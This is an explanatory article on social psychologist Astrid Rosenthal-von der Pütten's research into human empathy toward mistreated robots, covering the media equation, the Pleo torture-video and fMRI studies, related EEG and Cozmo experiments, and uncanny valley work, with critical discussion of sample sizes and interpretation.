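# Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten on human empathy toward mistreated robots

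## Who she is and why people treat machines socially

Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten is a German social psychologist who studies how people respond to robots and virtual characters. Her best-known work is a pair of studies, publicised in 2013, in which volunteers watched videos of someone caressing or "torturing" a toy dinosaur robot. She and her colleagues recorded the volunteers' feelings, skin conductance or brain activity, and found that people felt sorry for the dinosaur.

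She trained at the University of Duisburg-Essen, where she worked with the social psychologist Nicole Krämer and published as Astrid von der Pütten. Her 2014 dissertation, *Uncannily human*, was about the uncanny valley, the hypothesis that the more human a machine looks, the more people like it, until it looks almost human and their liking drops sharply. She is now a full professor at RWTH Aachen University and directs its chair Individual and Technology (iTec). GESDA, a Geneva science-policy foundation, lists her interests in its profile *Astrid Rosenthal von der Pütten* as the social effects of artificial entities, human-robot interaction and communication in social media.

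The chair's 2025 chapter about itself has the broad subtitle "Understanding Human Cognition, Emotion, and Behavior in Interactions with Intelligent Systems". Recent titles in the publication list of the chair, known in German as RWTH Aachen's *Lehrstuhl für Technik und Individuum*, concern how fast delivery robots pass pedestrians, healthcare workers who team up with robots, and social influences on teenagers' privacy decisions. Her group has also continued to study robot torture. The *BibTeX records* of dblp, a computer science bibliography, include the group's 2023 paper on how a robot's reactions to abuse affect people's empathy.

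### Social behaviour without belief

The background to this research is the media equation, the hypothesis that people respond to media and machines by the same social rules they apply to people. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass named it in a 1996 book. To test it, they took a known finding about how people treat each other, replaced one of the people with an ordinary desktop computer, and ran the study again.

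A surprising number of findings about how people treat each other still held when a computer took one person's place. Von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues (2010) review the main ones in *It doesn't matter what you are!* People rated a computer's performance more kindly when that same computer asked for the rating than when a different one did, much as they judge someone more kindly to their face. They thought a computer with a female voice knew more about love and relationships, and one with a male voice more about technology. They liked a computer more when it complimented them, even when they knew the compliments were random. When asked, the participants denied treating computers socially and said that doing so would be inappropriate.

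Nass and his colleagues called the phenomenon "ethopoeia" and explained it by habit. Speech, turn-taking and familiar roles such as teacher or interviewer are social cues, and for most of human history only people produced them. People therefore respond to these cues with a social script before they consider whether it fits. The evolutionary part of this explanation is hard to test, but the experimental results don't depend on it.

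The denials matter for what follows because they show that empathy, mind attribution and moral status are different things, though easy to confuse. Empathy is sharing or understanding another's apparent emotional state, and the part of it that consists of feeling sorry for the other is called empathic concern. Mind attribution is judging that something can feel (which psychologists call experience) or that it can plan and act (agency). A thing has moral status if it counts morally for its own sake, so that one can wrong it. Someone can pity a toy while believing that it feels nothing and seeing no harm in throwing it away, or be certain that a stranger has a mind without feeling anything for him.

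So politeness to a computer is poor evidence that a person thinks it has a mind. *Does Humanity Matter?* (Appel, von der Pütten and colleagues, 2012) gives a cruder example. If a virtual character fires a gun with a very loud bang, people will probably be equally frightened whether they think a human or an algorithm controls it. Their fright doesn't imply any belief about the character's mind.

The denials may prove little, since people who half-believed in the computer's feelings might be embarrassed to admit it. Better evidence comes from *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025), which collected 162 studies comparing how people treat human and machine partners that perform equally well. People were as willing to rely on the machine as on the human (a negligible difference of 0.02 standard deviations), but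 they credited the machine with much less capacity for intentional action, by about 0.7 standard deviations. These averages come from different sets of experiments, eighteen for trust and eleven for agency, so they do not show that the two responses differ within one person. Still, they make it hard to interpret the social response as a sign that people believe the machine has feelings.

Neither kind of measurement could show whether a machine has moral status. A rating of how much mind people see in a robot measures only their perception of it.

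### The agent and avatar experiment

If social cues do the work, then it should make no difference whether people believe that a human being is behind the machine. That is a testable claim, and von der Pütten, Krämer, Jonathan Gratch and Sin-Hwa Kang tested it in the 2010 paper. They used virtual characters, for which the comparison is easy to set up. A character run by a computer is an agent; one controlled by a person is an avatar. On the screen the two can be identical. (The papers in this area call this variable "agency", which has nothing to do with agency as a part of mind attribution. "Believed control" is less confusing.)

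The rival account, the Threshold Model of Social Influence, came from the psychologist Jim Blascovich and his colleagues. They argued that a virtual character influences people socially only when people feel they are communicating meaningfully with someone. That feeling depends on whether they believe a human controls the character and on how realistically it behaves. If they believe a human is in control, the character can influence them even when its behaviour is unrealistic, but if they think it is software, it has to behave very realistically.

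The threshold model predicts that the social response will be distinctly weakest when people take the character for software and it also behaves unrealistically. The original media equation predicts no differences, since every version of the character speaks and asks questions. The paper adds a revised form of the media equation, based on a suggestion by Nass himself, in which more social cues produce more social behaviour. If so, realistic behaviour should matter, but whether people think a person or software controls the character should not.

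Eighty-three people from the Los Angeles area, aged 18 to 65, took part for $20 each. A female character on a large screen asked each of them three questions: what their most special experience of the previous day had been, which of their characteristics they were proudest of, and what had been the biggest disappointment of their life. The experimenter told about half of them that the character was a software program. The others were falsely told that a second participant was sitting in another room and that the character copied this person's head movements. Everyone got the same system, the Rapport Agent, which Gratch's group had built to imitate a good listener. A woman had recorded the questions beforehand, and the experimenter triggered them by hand.

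The other variable was whether the character nodded. For half of the participants, she gave quick double nods while they talked, timed by software that tracked their voice and head, and a slower nod when they finished an answer. For the other half, she breathed, blinked and shifted her posture but never nodded, in effect staring at them.

The team then measured twenty numerical outcomes. Participants filled in questionnaires on their own mood, their impression of the character, their rapport with it, and "social presence", the sense of being with a real social partner. The researchers counted words, filler sounds, broken-off words, and the good qualities people claimed for themselves. Separately, two coders judged how intimate the disappointments were.

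Believed control affected one of them. People who thought they were talking to software felt more scared and ashamed afterwards than people who thought a human was listening (p = .022, about 6 per cent of the variance). Nodding affected three of them. People said almost twice as much to a character that nodded, averaging 226 words against 119, and felt more strongly that they and the character were aware of each other. They also judged the nodding character to be weaker and more naive, perhaps because she had nodded at everything they said. Neither variable affected how much people disclosed about themselves, and there was no sign of the combined effect that the threshold model predicts.

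Von der Pütten and colleagues concluded that the threshold model had failed and that the revised media equation fitted best. Their data favour that conclusion, but only slightly. With twenty outcomes and the usual 5 per cent cut-off, chance alone would produce about one "effect" per variable. Believed control produced one and nodding produced three, which is not many more than chance would. The most convincing of the three is the word count, because it measures behaviour and the difference was large.

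The bigger problem is that the case against the threshold model rests on null results. The paper includes the caveat that a null hypothesis cannot technically be verified. The study was also small for this purpose. With about forty people on each side of the comparison, it had only slightly more than a one-in-four chance of finding a statistically significant result if the true difference was 0.3 standard deviations.

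The design also had a problem, which the same group pointed out two years later. Even the staring character had a human face and voice, so even that condition offered plenty of social cues. Appel and colleagues therefore replaced the nodding comparison with a starker one. Ninety new participants answered the same three questions, either asked by the virtual character or shown in a plain text window, and again half of them believed they were interacting with a person.

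The result was much the same, with one exception. People who believed their partner was human reported more social presence, 4.2 against 3.2 on a seven-point scale (p = .001). None of the other nineteen outcomes differed. The researchers suspected that the scale's wording caused the difference, since it asks among other things whether the other seems "sentient (conscious and alive)". That wording is a flaw in a measure of social behaviour, but the item is also the closest in the battery to measuring mind attribution. It is therefore telling that believing in a human partner affected this scale and no other outcome.

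The character did better than the text window on three of twenty outcomes. One of these was attention, but that result is doubtful because written questions stay on the screen and spoken ones do not. People also talked no longer to the character than to the text window, which is hard for the social-cue account to explain. If adding nods to a face doubles the number of words people say, adding the whole face should also have some effect. Perhaps the blank stare in the 2010 study discouraged people from talking, rather than the nods encouraging them.

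### How the threshold model fares now

One reply from defenders of the threshold model is that critics have tested too crude a version of it. They say only deliberate responses should depend on whether people believe a human is in control, while automatic ones, such as flinching at a gunshot, should be the same for agents and avatars. This reply is less useful for the 2010 experiment, because most of its outcomes were deliberate ratings on a questionnaire. Appel and colleagues add that telling someone about the worst disappointment of your life is not an automatic response either.

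The other reply is to pool the studies to overcome their small samples. *Avatars Versus Agents* (Fox, Ahn and colleagues, 2015) did this first. Jeremy Bailenson, one of the threshold model's originators, was a co-author. The paper found that avatars had more social influence than agents. But it combined ratings, moods, task scores and bodily measures, as Zhou and colleagues complain, so the result doesn't show which responses depend on belief.

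A 2023 meta-analysis by Felnhofer, Knaust, Weiss and three co-authors covered twenty studies in immersive virtual reality, with 911 participants, and analysed each type of response separately. Believing that a human controlled the character raised social presence by 0.65 standard deviations and made people's evaluation of the character more favourable by 0.30, but had no detectable effect on behaviour. These results are close to what the threshold model's defenders would want, and the 2010 experiment would usually have missed an effect of 0.30 on evaluation. However, the effects of belief may differ in size between immersive virtual reality and a desktop monitor.

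The larger collection by Zhou and colleagues partly supports each side. People disclosed as much to machine partners as to human ones, which was the task in both of von der Pütten's experiments, so her null result on self-disclosure has held up well. People did like machine partners less on average, but the gap was only 0.06 standard deviations in studies where the human and the machine looked the same, against 0.54 where they looked different. One would expect this if liking depends on visible cues rather than belief.

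Belief does seem to affect how well people treat the partner. They shared less money with machines and made less effort to take the machine's perspective, a difference of 0.65 standard deviations. They also behaved less morally towards machines and felt less guilt, a difference of 0.38. The first figure comes from only nine studies and the second from eight, but the results are unusually consistent. Nearly all the machines were older systems, scripted or secretly run by a human operator, and no study of generative AI met the criteria for inclusion.

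The title "It doesn't matter what you are!" fits an experiment in which people talked about themselves to a character who listened. Participants didn't have to give anything up for her, and nothing bad happened to her. When something bad does happen, people still care, though they are less generous to machines than to humans. In Cyberball, a computer ball-tossing game in which the other players can leave somebody out, participants compensated an excluded agent, as people do for an excluded human. Zhou and colleagues note that the effect was smaller than for human victims.

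## Experiments and brain scans of people watching a robot being mistreated

The Cyberball players who compensated an agent had only seen it left out of a ball game. Rosenthal-von der Pütten wanted to know how people react when a machine is treated much more roughly. According to Mental Floss' *New Study Shows Humans Feel Empathy for Robots*, the idea came from a discussion of a YouTube video in which people destroy a dinosaur robot. She found the video amusing but had mixed feelings about it.

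### The dinosaur videos

Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues reported the first study in *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot* (2012, in print 2013). Rosenthal-von der Pütten also described the work in an interview for The Verge's *The robots are coming, but will we love them?*. The robot was Pleo, a toy baby dinosaur about the size of a small dog, made by Ugobe. In the friendly video, a hand strokes the dinosaur's neck and body while it purrs and wags its tail. In the torture video, the same hand wraps its head in plastic, batters its body and strangles it with a makeshift noose. The dinosaur thrashes about and, according to Scientific American's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots*, makes crying and choking noises.

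Forty people watched both videos. Some had spent ten minutes with a Pleo beforehand, and the others had never seen one. This was a 2×2 design, with two kinds of video crossed with contact or no contact. Because everyone saw both videos, the researchers could compare each person's reactions to the torture and the caresses, which controlled for some people being more excitable than others. The effect of earlier contact was harder to detect because it required comparing different people.

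The team measured skin conductance and asked participants how they felt and what they thought of the videos and the robot. The torture video raised participants' arousal. After it, they reported more negative and fewer positive feelings and said they felt sorry for the robot. Participants who had previously interacted with a Pleo reacted no differently from those who had not.

To measure skin conductance, researchers pass a tiny current between two electrodes, usually on the fingers. The part of the nervous system that readies the body for action also controls the sweat glands, and sweat conducts electricity, so conductance rises when a person becomes aroused. This measure is useful when people might be embarrassed to admit that they pity a toy, but it can't distinguish pleasant from unpleasant arousal or show what caused it. Someone who pitied Pleo, someone disgusted by the torturer and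 someone who found the mistreatment funny could all produce the same curve.

The torture video is also full of blows, thrashing and choking noises, which might arouse a viewer who didn't care about the victim. The first study had no video of a person beating an ordinary object, so we can't tell how much of the arousal came from the commotion. The evidence for empathy therefore comes mainly from the questionnaires. Participants saw both videos and could easily have guessed which answers the researchers wanted, but the skin conductance results make it less likely that they felt nothing and just gave those answers.

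Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues concluded that acquaintance with the robot does not appear to matter, but their null result is weak evidence for this. If the groups were equal, each had twenty people, and a comparison of that size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is very large, about 0.9 standard deviations. The acquaintance also lasted only ten minutes.

### The woman, the robot and the green box

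The first study couldn't show how pity for a robot compares with pity for a person. For the second, the team put fourteen new participants in a brain scanner and showed them the Pleo videos and videos of a woman being treated the same way, including with the plastic bag and noose. Control videos showed someone treating a box kindly or violently. The robot and the box were green, and the woman wore green.

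The researchers used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures brain activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. When a patch of brain tissue becomes more active, it receives more oxygen-rich blood than it needs. Oxygen changes the magnetic properties of blood, so the scanner can detect the change a few seconds later. The whole brain is always active, so the signal has no useful zero point. Researchers therefore calculate a contrast by subtracting the signal during one kind of video from the signal during another, at each of many thousands of points in the brain. They then test whether the difference is bigger than chance would produce.

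Which videos they subtract matters a great deal. "Robot tortured minus robot caressed" isolates the response to violence against the robot. "Woman tortured minus robot tortured" compares the two victims, but it also picks up everything else that distinguishes a woman from a plastic dinosaur. A better test of whether violence affects people more when the victim is human is a difference between differences:

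(woman tortured − woman caressed) − (robot tortured − robot caressed)

If this is above zero in some region, violence raises activity there more for the woman than for the robot.

The published accounts of the results differ in emphasis. *Neural correlates of empathy towards robots*, a 2013 conference abstract by Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Schulte and colleagues, reported that violence against the robot and violence against the human produced similar activity in "classic limbic structures", a loose term for deep brain regions involved in emotion. The press release, *Humans feel empathy for robots* (2013), reported the similar activity when the robot and the human received affection. The full journal article, *Investigations on empathy towards humans and robots using fMRI* (2014), again reported broadly similar activity, with a stronger response to the abused woman.

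These statements can all be true because they describe different contrasts. The accounts also agree that participants seemed more concerned for the woman than for the robot when someone was hurting them, which is the most important difference. Mental Floss nevertheless reported that people empathise with robots as much as with other people.

Some scientific papers have also described the 2014 fMRI study carelessly. According to the review *Can You Activate Me?*, the data showed no difference between human and robot victims in areas of "emotional resonance". Another review, *Understanding the neural mechanisms of empathy toward robots to shape future applications*, lists the amygdala, insula and inferior frontal gyrus as regions that responded similarly, but omits the stronger response to the woman. In *Empathy-related individual differences in brain responses to robot and human pain*, Chin,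 Haring and colleagues (2026) cite the study in their introduction as finding a difference between responses to violence against humans and against robots, but in their discussion as finding none.

The difference was in the right putamen, which responded more to violence against the woman than against the robot. Cross, Riddoch and colleagues (2019), in *A neurocognitive investigation of the impact of socialising with a robot*, describe the putamen as a region implicated in emotion processing. It is better known for its role in controlling movement, so extra activity there is weak evidence of greater pity. Participants' own reports are more helpful, and according to Cross and colleagues, these were also stronger for a human victim.

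According to The Verge, the scans showed no significant difference between the box videos and the others. Taken at face value, this would mean that the participants' brains responded to the beating of a box much as they did to the beating of a woman. Rosenthal-von der Pütten suspected a flaw in the videos. One participant had told her of feeling sympathy during the violent box video because the person hitting the box seemed to hurt her hand. Rosenthal-von der Pütten said that she would probably use a disembodied hammer next time, and that her main interest was in comparing the human with the robot.

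Her explanation is plausible, though it rests on one participant's remark. If it is right, it also weakens the other results, because viewers who winced for the torturer's hand when it hit the box may have done the same when it hit the dinosaur. Some of the brain activity that looks like empathy for a robot would then be empathy for a person.

### From brain activity to empathy

The scans also showed no difference between responses to the woman and the box, which may simply reflect the small sample. With fourteen people, a single comparison has only about a 40 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect (half a standard deviation), and correcting for the thousands of points in a brain scan lowers the chance further. The same limitation applies to the comparison between the woman and the robot, so the lack of a difference there doesn't establish that the brain responds similarly to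 both.

Suppose, though, that a much larger study found strong activity in the amygdala and insula whenever somebody hurt the robot. Would that show empathy? It depends on how often those regions are active without it. By Bayes' rule,

odds of empathy after the scan = odds before × P(activity if there is empathy) / P(activity if there is none)

If a brain region were active in 80 per cent of situations that involve empathy and 60 per cent of those that don't (these numbers are invented), seeing it active would raise a 50 per cent probability of empathy to only 57 per cent. The scan would be far more informative if the region were rarely active without empathy.

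It is doubtful that activity in the "pain matrix" is a specific sign of empathy. Empathy researchers often study this set of brain regions, which includes the insula and parts of the cingulate cortex and responds both when people are in pain and when they see others in pain. As Cross and colleagues acknowledge, several critics argue that these regions respond to anything that grabs attention, painful or not. If they are right, the sight of a hand strangling a toy dinosaur could activate the regions simply because it grabs attention.

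Rosenthal-von der Pütten told The Verge that she picked Pleo because it was fairly cheap and had lifelike sounds and tail movements. Pleo looks like a baby animal and whimpers, so it probably gets more sympathy than most machines. Neither study included a stuffed animal, which might also have got some sympathy. All the participants watched short videos, so the results concern first reactions to a robot on a screen.

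### Five days with a robot at home

People respond less to a robot's apparent pain than to a person's, perhaps because they have spent their whole lives around other people and almost no time around robots. If so, the gap should shrink as they get to know a robot. Cross and colleagues tested this by giving participants much more time with a robot than the ten minutes people had spent with Pleo.

The researchers recruited 28 students at Bangor University in Wales and analysed 26, after one dropped out and another moved too much in the scanner. Each student had a scan, took home a Cozmo for five days, and came back for an identical scan on the last day. Cozmo is a palm-sized toy robot with a small screen for a face and arms like a forklift's. It recognises faces, plays games and has an "emotion engine" that affects how it reacts. For example, it reacts more strongly to losing a game if its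 frustration value is already high. The researchers told the students to spend at least half an hour a day with it and to invite a friend round to play with it.

In the scanner, participants watched ten-second videos of either Cozmo or an actress with wires attached to the head. A red light came on, and the robot or the woman reacted as if to a painful or pleasant electric current, though there was no current. In the pain videos, the actress winced and clenched her teeth, while Cozmo rolled rapidly backwards with its eyes tilted down and its arms up. Both giggled in the pleasure videos.

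The analysis used repetition suppression, the tendency of brain cells to respond less when they have just responded to something similar. Seeing the woman in pain should weaken the response to seeing Cozmo in pain straight afterwards if the same cells deal with both, but not if different cells do. This helps with a weakness of ordinary fMRI, in which two groups of cells at the same spot can look like one. Cross and colleagues preregistered the prediction that this carry-over between human and robot would grow after five days with Cozmo.

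They looked for it in seven regions of the pain matrix. They located these regions in each student's brain by showing a short Pixar film in which, among other things, an alligator bites the main character.

The carry-over did not grow in any of the regions, and the response to Cozmo's pain didn't increase either. The students' own ratings were consistent with this. They saw Cozmo's expressions as less intense than the woman's both before and after the five days. On a seven-point scale of how much they felt the robot overlapped with themselves, the median was 3 both times, similar to their rating for a stranger.

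One result was in the opposite direction. Between the two scans, activity in the secondary somatosensory cortex, which helps to process touch, rose less for the robot than for the woman (p = .01 on the left side of the brain and .02 on the right). A strict correction for testing seven regions would require a p-value below about .007, and Cross and colleagues say that the finding needs replication.

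The null result may be due to Cozmo's character. In its logs, 89 per cent of its behaviour was classed as emotionally mixed, so the students rarely saw it clearly happy or clearly upset. Lack of effort does not explain the result, because the students spent an average of 192 minutes with Cozmo, more than the required 150, and leaving out the six who played for less than two hours did not change the outcome.

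The study also had no control group that spent the five days without a robot. If people react less the second time they see the same videos, that could have hidden a small increase in empathy for the robot. Although 26 people is a respectable number for an fMRI study, a sample of that size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting only a fairly large change, of about 0.6 standard deviations.

So the study makes it unlikely that a few days of play lead people to respond to a robot's pain much more as they would to a person's. Longer contact might have a larger effect. Cross and colleagues mention a five-month study in which toddlers came to touch and look after a robot in their classroom much as they did other children. That study did not measure empathy directly, though, and toddlers may not share adults' ideas about what a robot is.

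### Other ways of measuring the response

In *Measuring empathy for human and robot hand pain using electroencephalography* (2015), Suzuki, Galli and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalps of fifteen adults as they looked at pictures of human and robot hands, some in painful situations such as a knife cutting a finger. Electroencephalography (EEG) is poor at locating activity in the brain but can time it to within milliseconds. About a third of a second after such a picture appears, the brain produces a wave called the P3. The early, rising part of the wave was larger for painful pictures only when the hand was human, while the later, falling part was larger for painful pictures of both human and robot hands.

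Suzuki and colleagues concluded that empathy for robots starts out weaker than empathy for humans but later reaches the same level. However, the direct test of whether pain affected the early response more for human hands than for robot hands did not reach statistical significance.

In 2026, Chin and colleagues ran an experiment with a wider range of victims, editing photographs of ten human and ten robot faces so that a needle seemed to pierce them. When they asked 63 people online to describe what each face was feeling, "pain" was the most common word for both humans and robots with needles in them. "Broken" was among the ten most common words only for the robots.

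In the main experiment, 39 students rated how much pain each face was feeling. They gave the human faces higher ratings overall, but the needle raised the ratings of robots and humans by the same amount. The ratings measure mind attribution more than empathy, since the question was about what the robot felt. They may not measure mind attribution either, because someone asked to rate a robot's pain can play along without believing the robot feels any.

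Chin and colleagues measured blood flow in the front of the brain by shining near-infrared light through the forehead. They found no difference between responses to human and robot pain, but they also found none between responses to faces with and without a needle, even when the faces were human. Because the measure didn't pick up the effect of a needle in a person's face, it can't show that people respond equally to a needle in a robot's. Near-infrared light doesn't reach deep regions such as the amygdala. The study also left out the temporoparietal junction, further back in the brain, where Chin and colleagues note that earlier work found a difference between humans and humanoid robots.

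That earlier finding fits the review *Robots As Intentional Agents*, which concludes that brain regions associated with empathy and with thinking about other minds respond to robots across many tasks, but less than they do to people. It also concludes that the response depends on how much of a mind people see in the robot or person.

Bodily measures and people's own reports don't always match either. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, showed each of 201 people one of three videos of someone abusing a robot, while software analysed their faces through their webcams. People reported about as much anger over a humanoid robot (4.12 on average) as over a simpler two-legged one (4.19), and less over a six-legged "spider" (3.04). But the software counted an average of 0.42 brief expressions of anger per viewer for the two-legged robot, compared with only 0.06 for the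 humanoid and 0.01 for the spider.

The videos showed different kinds of abuse, so they don't allow a clean comparison between the robots. Still, viewers said they minded what happened to the humanoid, even though hardly any of them showed it on their faces.

The abuser in the spider video broke off the robot's legs one by one. In their written responses, some viewers took this as a test of how well it could walk with shorter legs, while others felt sad and were puzzled by it. One wrote that the robot "is not real and has no feelings", and that the video "made me feel a bit sad for some reason".

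## Surveys, brain scans and field observation of humanlike machines

Pleo looks like a baby animal and Cozmo like a tiny forklift. Some roboticists try to build machines that look like people, and it isn't obvious whether this would get a robot more sympathy or less. People might feel more for something with a face and hands like theirs, or they might find it creepy and want to get away from it.

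The uncanny valley hypothesis, which the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970, predicts both reactions at different degrees of human likeness. His graph plots people's affinity for a thing against how human it looks. In *Individual differences predict sensitivity to the uncanny valley*, MacDorman and Entezari (2015) explain that affinity drops when a figure looks so human that its remaining nonhuman features stand out and unnerve people. Affinity recovers only when nobody can tell the figure from a real human, and movement is supposed to make the valley deeper.

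People may also find a robot unsettling because of the mind they think it has. In *The Uncanny of Mind in a Machine*, Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues asked people online to read descriptions of a new generation of robots. Readers found robots with the ability to feel the eeriest, followed by robots that could plan and control themselves, and then robots with no mind. This suggests that a more lifelike robot may not get more sympathy, because the ability to feel put these readers off even though it is the best reason to care about a robot's pain.

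Rosenthal-von der Pütten's studies of humanlike machines measured liking, fear and curiosity rather than empathy. They are only indirect evidence about empathy, because people can pity something they find creepy.

### Ratings of forty robots

Researchers who test Mori's curve often decide for themselves which robots count as humanlike. In *How design characteristics of robots determine evaluation and uncanny valley related responses*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Krämer (2014) instead asked the public, showing 151 people standardised pictures of 40 robots in an online survey. They then used cluster analysis, which groups items with similar scores, to sort the robots into six groups.

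Nearly all the robots in the groups that people found most threatening had two legs. These groups included the androids, which are built to look as human as possible, and a group of humanoids, which have a roughly human body but are plainly machines. People liked the androids more than those humanoids and found them more familiar, although under Mori's hypothesis the androids should have been the ones to fall into the valley.

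The ratings also showed a problem with the horizontal axis of his graph. People rated the robots in two of the groups as neither humanlike nor mechanical. A robot that looks less human therefore doesn't necessarily look more mechanical, so Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Krämer advise researchers to measure the two qualities separately.

They also tested the shape of the curve. Mori's line goes up, down and up again, and the simplest equation that can produce this shape is a cubic one. Straight lines and quadratic curves, which have too few turns to do so, described the ratings better than a cubic curve did.

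This is weaker evidence against Mori than it sounds, because the final rise in his graph ends at real people and all forty pictures showed robots. The androids' higher likability is stronger evidence against him, since the survey did cover that part of the graph.

Other researchers have also struggled to cover the whole graph. In *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, Mara, Appel and Gnambs pooled 49 studies with 3,556 participants. Participants liked robots more as the robots went from barely to moderately humanlike, but too few studies had used very humanlike robots to test whether liking then fell. In *A meta-analysis of the uncanny*, Diel covered 72 studies and found no consensus among researchers on theory or methods.

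### Does everybody feel it?

An average can suggest a valley that most people don't have. Suppose that three people in ten rate an android two points lower than its humanlikeness would predict, and the other seven rate it exactly as predicted. The average is then 0.6 points too low, although most people feel nothing unusual. (These numbers are invented.)

MacDorman and Entezari looked for traits that make people more sensitive to the uncanny valley. They showed videos of androids to at least 489 people and measured nine traits. People found the androids eerier and less warm if they were more neurotic or anxious, held more fundamentalist religious beliefs, or were more disturbed by reminders that humans are animals. *The Topography of the Uncanny Valley* describes two later experiments that both found a valley, but a personal need for structure made a difference in only one.

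In 2015, the journal Interaction Studies published MacDorman and Entezari's article with a set of commentaries, including "The uncanny valley phenomenon: Does it affect all of us?" by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and the robotics researcher Astrid Weiss. Researchers can learn from a list of traits that anxious people react more strongly than calm ones, but not whether calm people react at all. To find out, they have to measure each person's own valley, which Rosenthal-von der Pütten did in her next brain-imaging study.

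### Gifts from people and robots

Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Mechanisms for Accepting and Rejecting Artificial Social Partners*, recruited 26 volunteers, mostly students, and analysed fMRI scans from 21 of them. The volunteers saw six pictures from each of six categories:

- mechanoid robots, which make no attempt to look human
- humanoid robots, with a human body shape but no clear facial features
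- androids
- "artificial humans"
- people with physical impairments
- people without physical impairments

In 72 rating trials, they saw each picture twice and rated how likable, familiar and humanlike it was. In another 108 trials, they saw two pictures in a row and chose which of the two they would rather get a present from. The researchers had told them that every person and robot had already picked one of four gifts: a cinema voucher, a bottle of sparkling wine, a packet of dishwasher tablets or some toilet deodoriser blocks. A volunteer therefore had to decide whose taste to trust. (Everyone actually got the cinema voucher.)

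To measure each volunteer's valley, the team drew a straight line relating that person's liking to humanlikeness, leaving out the artificial humans. They then checked how far the artificial humans fell below the line. In another invented example, if the line predicted a likability of 3.2 and the volunteer gave 2.0, the valley would be 1.2 points deep. Eighteen of the 21 volunteers had a statistically significant valley, so the effect in this sample didn't come from just a few people. But 21 young adults from one campus can't represent everyone.

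Volunteers rated people with physical impairments as slightly less humanlike than other people, which the researchers attributed to lower familiarity. Presumably none of the volunteers doubted that these people were human, so the scale seems to measure how typical a body looks. It would be a mistake to treat it as a measure of whether volunteers attributed a mind or moral status to the people they rated.

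A bigger complication is that the artificial humans, which received low ratings, were altered photographs of people, not robots. The team started with portraits of people who had undergone extreme plastic surgery, photographed volunteers in matching poses to supply the bodies, and removed colour until the skin was light grey. The heads and bodies didn't quite match in size.

Androids often have a stiff posture or visible mechanical parts, so people immediately classify them as machines. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues wanted pictures that looked as unnatural as an android but lacked these clues. They also drew on an earlier argument that real people can fall into the uncanny valley if they look odd enough.

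That is a sensible way to produce a strong effect, but it makes the effect harder to interpret. Grey skin can suggest illness or death, and some people dislike the look of heavy plastic surgery. Either could lower a rating without any confusion between human and machine. When the researchers included the androids in the calculation, they still found a significant valley, but the artificial humans still contributed to it. In a separate check, volunteers liked androids less than their humanlikeness predicted, compared with humanoids and with people without impairments. There is therefore evidence for a valley among actual robots, but it is weaker than the main result.

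### How the brain might produce a valley

The team looked for brain regions whose activity followed the ratings. The temporoparietal junction, which helps people think about what others believe, became steadily more active as the pictures became more humanlike. Activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which also helps with thinking about other minds, differed mainly between pictures of people and all the other pictures.

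In part of the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, activity fell as robots and artificial humans became more humanlike, but real people produced an intermediate response. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which tracks how much people value things, followed both likability and humanlikeness. This region responded less to the artificial humans than a straight line would predict (p = .008), so it also showed an uncanny valley.

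The researchers proposed that the brain produces this last pattern by multiplying two of the others, the rising signal in the temporoparietal junction and the more complicated one in the fusiform gyrus. Some invented numbers show how this could work.

| Picture | Temporoparietal junction | Fusiform gyrus | Product |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mechanoid robot | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Humanoid robot | 2 | 3 | 6 |
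| Android | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Artificial human | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Real person | 5 | 2.5 | 12.5 |

The product rises, levels off, drops for the artificial human and rises sharply for the real person. Adding the signals instead would give 5 for all four nonhuman categories, because one signal rises as much as the other falls. The value of 2.5 for the real person is the average of the four numbers above it. If the fusiform signal had kept falling to zero, the product for a real person would also be zero. The brain must therefore distinguish people from nonhumans before it multiplies the signals, and the team suggests that the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex helps with this.

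The brain does perform this kind of multiplication when it combines information from different senses, but many formulas could fit the average responses to six categories, including one that starts with humanlikeness and subtracts a penalty for anything nearly human. The scans can't establish the order of the steps either, because the scanner recorded one image of the brain every two seconds. The researchers also found no direct link between activity in the temporoparietal junction and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, so the first signal would have to reach the second region by some other route.

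They also reported that volunteers with a deeper valley in their ratings tended to have a deeper one in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (a correlation of 0.58). With 21 people, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about 0.2 and 0.8. When the team measured the valley another way, the correlation fell to 0.41 and was no longer significant. They call this result exploratory.

Volunteers usually preferred a gift from a human, and their ratings of likability, familiarity and humanlikeness together predicted 86 per cent of their choices. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked the difference in value between the two options when one was a human, and the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex did so when neither was.

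The team also describes a signal in the amygdala that predicted the rejection of artificial agents. Amygdala activity was higher when the two options were closer in value, whether or not either was human, so the signal doesn't measure rejection directly. But volunteers whose amygdala tracked value more strongly accepted fewer gifts from androids and artificial humans (p = .019). This link would need a much larger sample to be convincing.

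### Half a second with an android

In a later study, *Neural correlates of the uncanny valley effect for robots and hyper-realistic masks*, Fitzpatrick, Byrne and colleagues (2025) used EEG instead of fMRI. They showed photographs of human faces, androids and mechanical-looking robots for half a second each to 29 people, who pressed a button to say whether each was human or a robot. In a second experiment, 30 other people sorted bare faces from faces in Halloween masks or very realistic silicone masks.

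In the simplest comparison, the researchers averaged the signals from four electrodes at the back of the head and found no convincing difference between human faces and either androids or silicone masks. They then trained a computer program to tell the categories apart from the pattern across all the electrodes, and tested it on trials it had not been trained on. It distinguished androids from humans with up to 62 per cent accuracy and silicone masks from bare faces with up to 76 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Its accuracy was highest about 100 to 200 milliseconds after the picture appeared and again at around 600.

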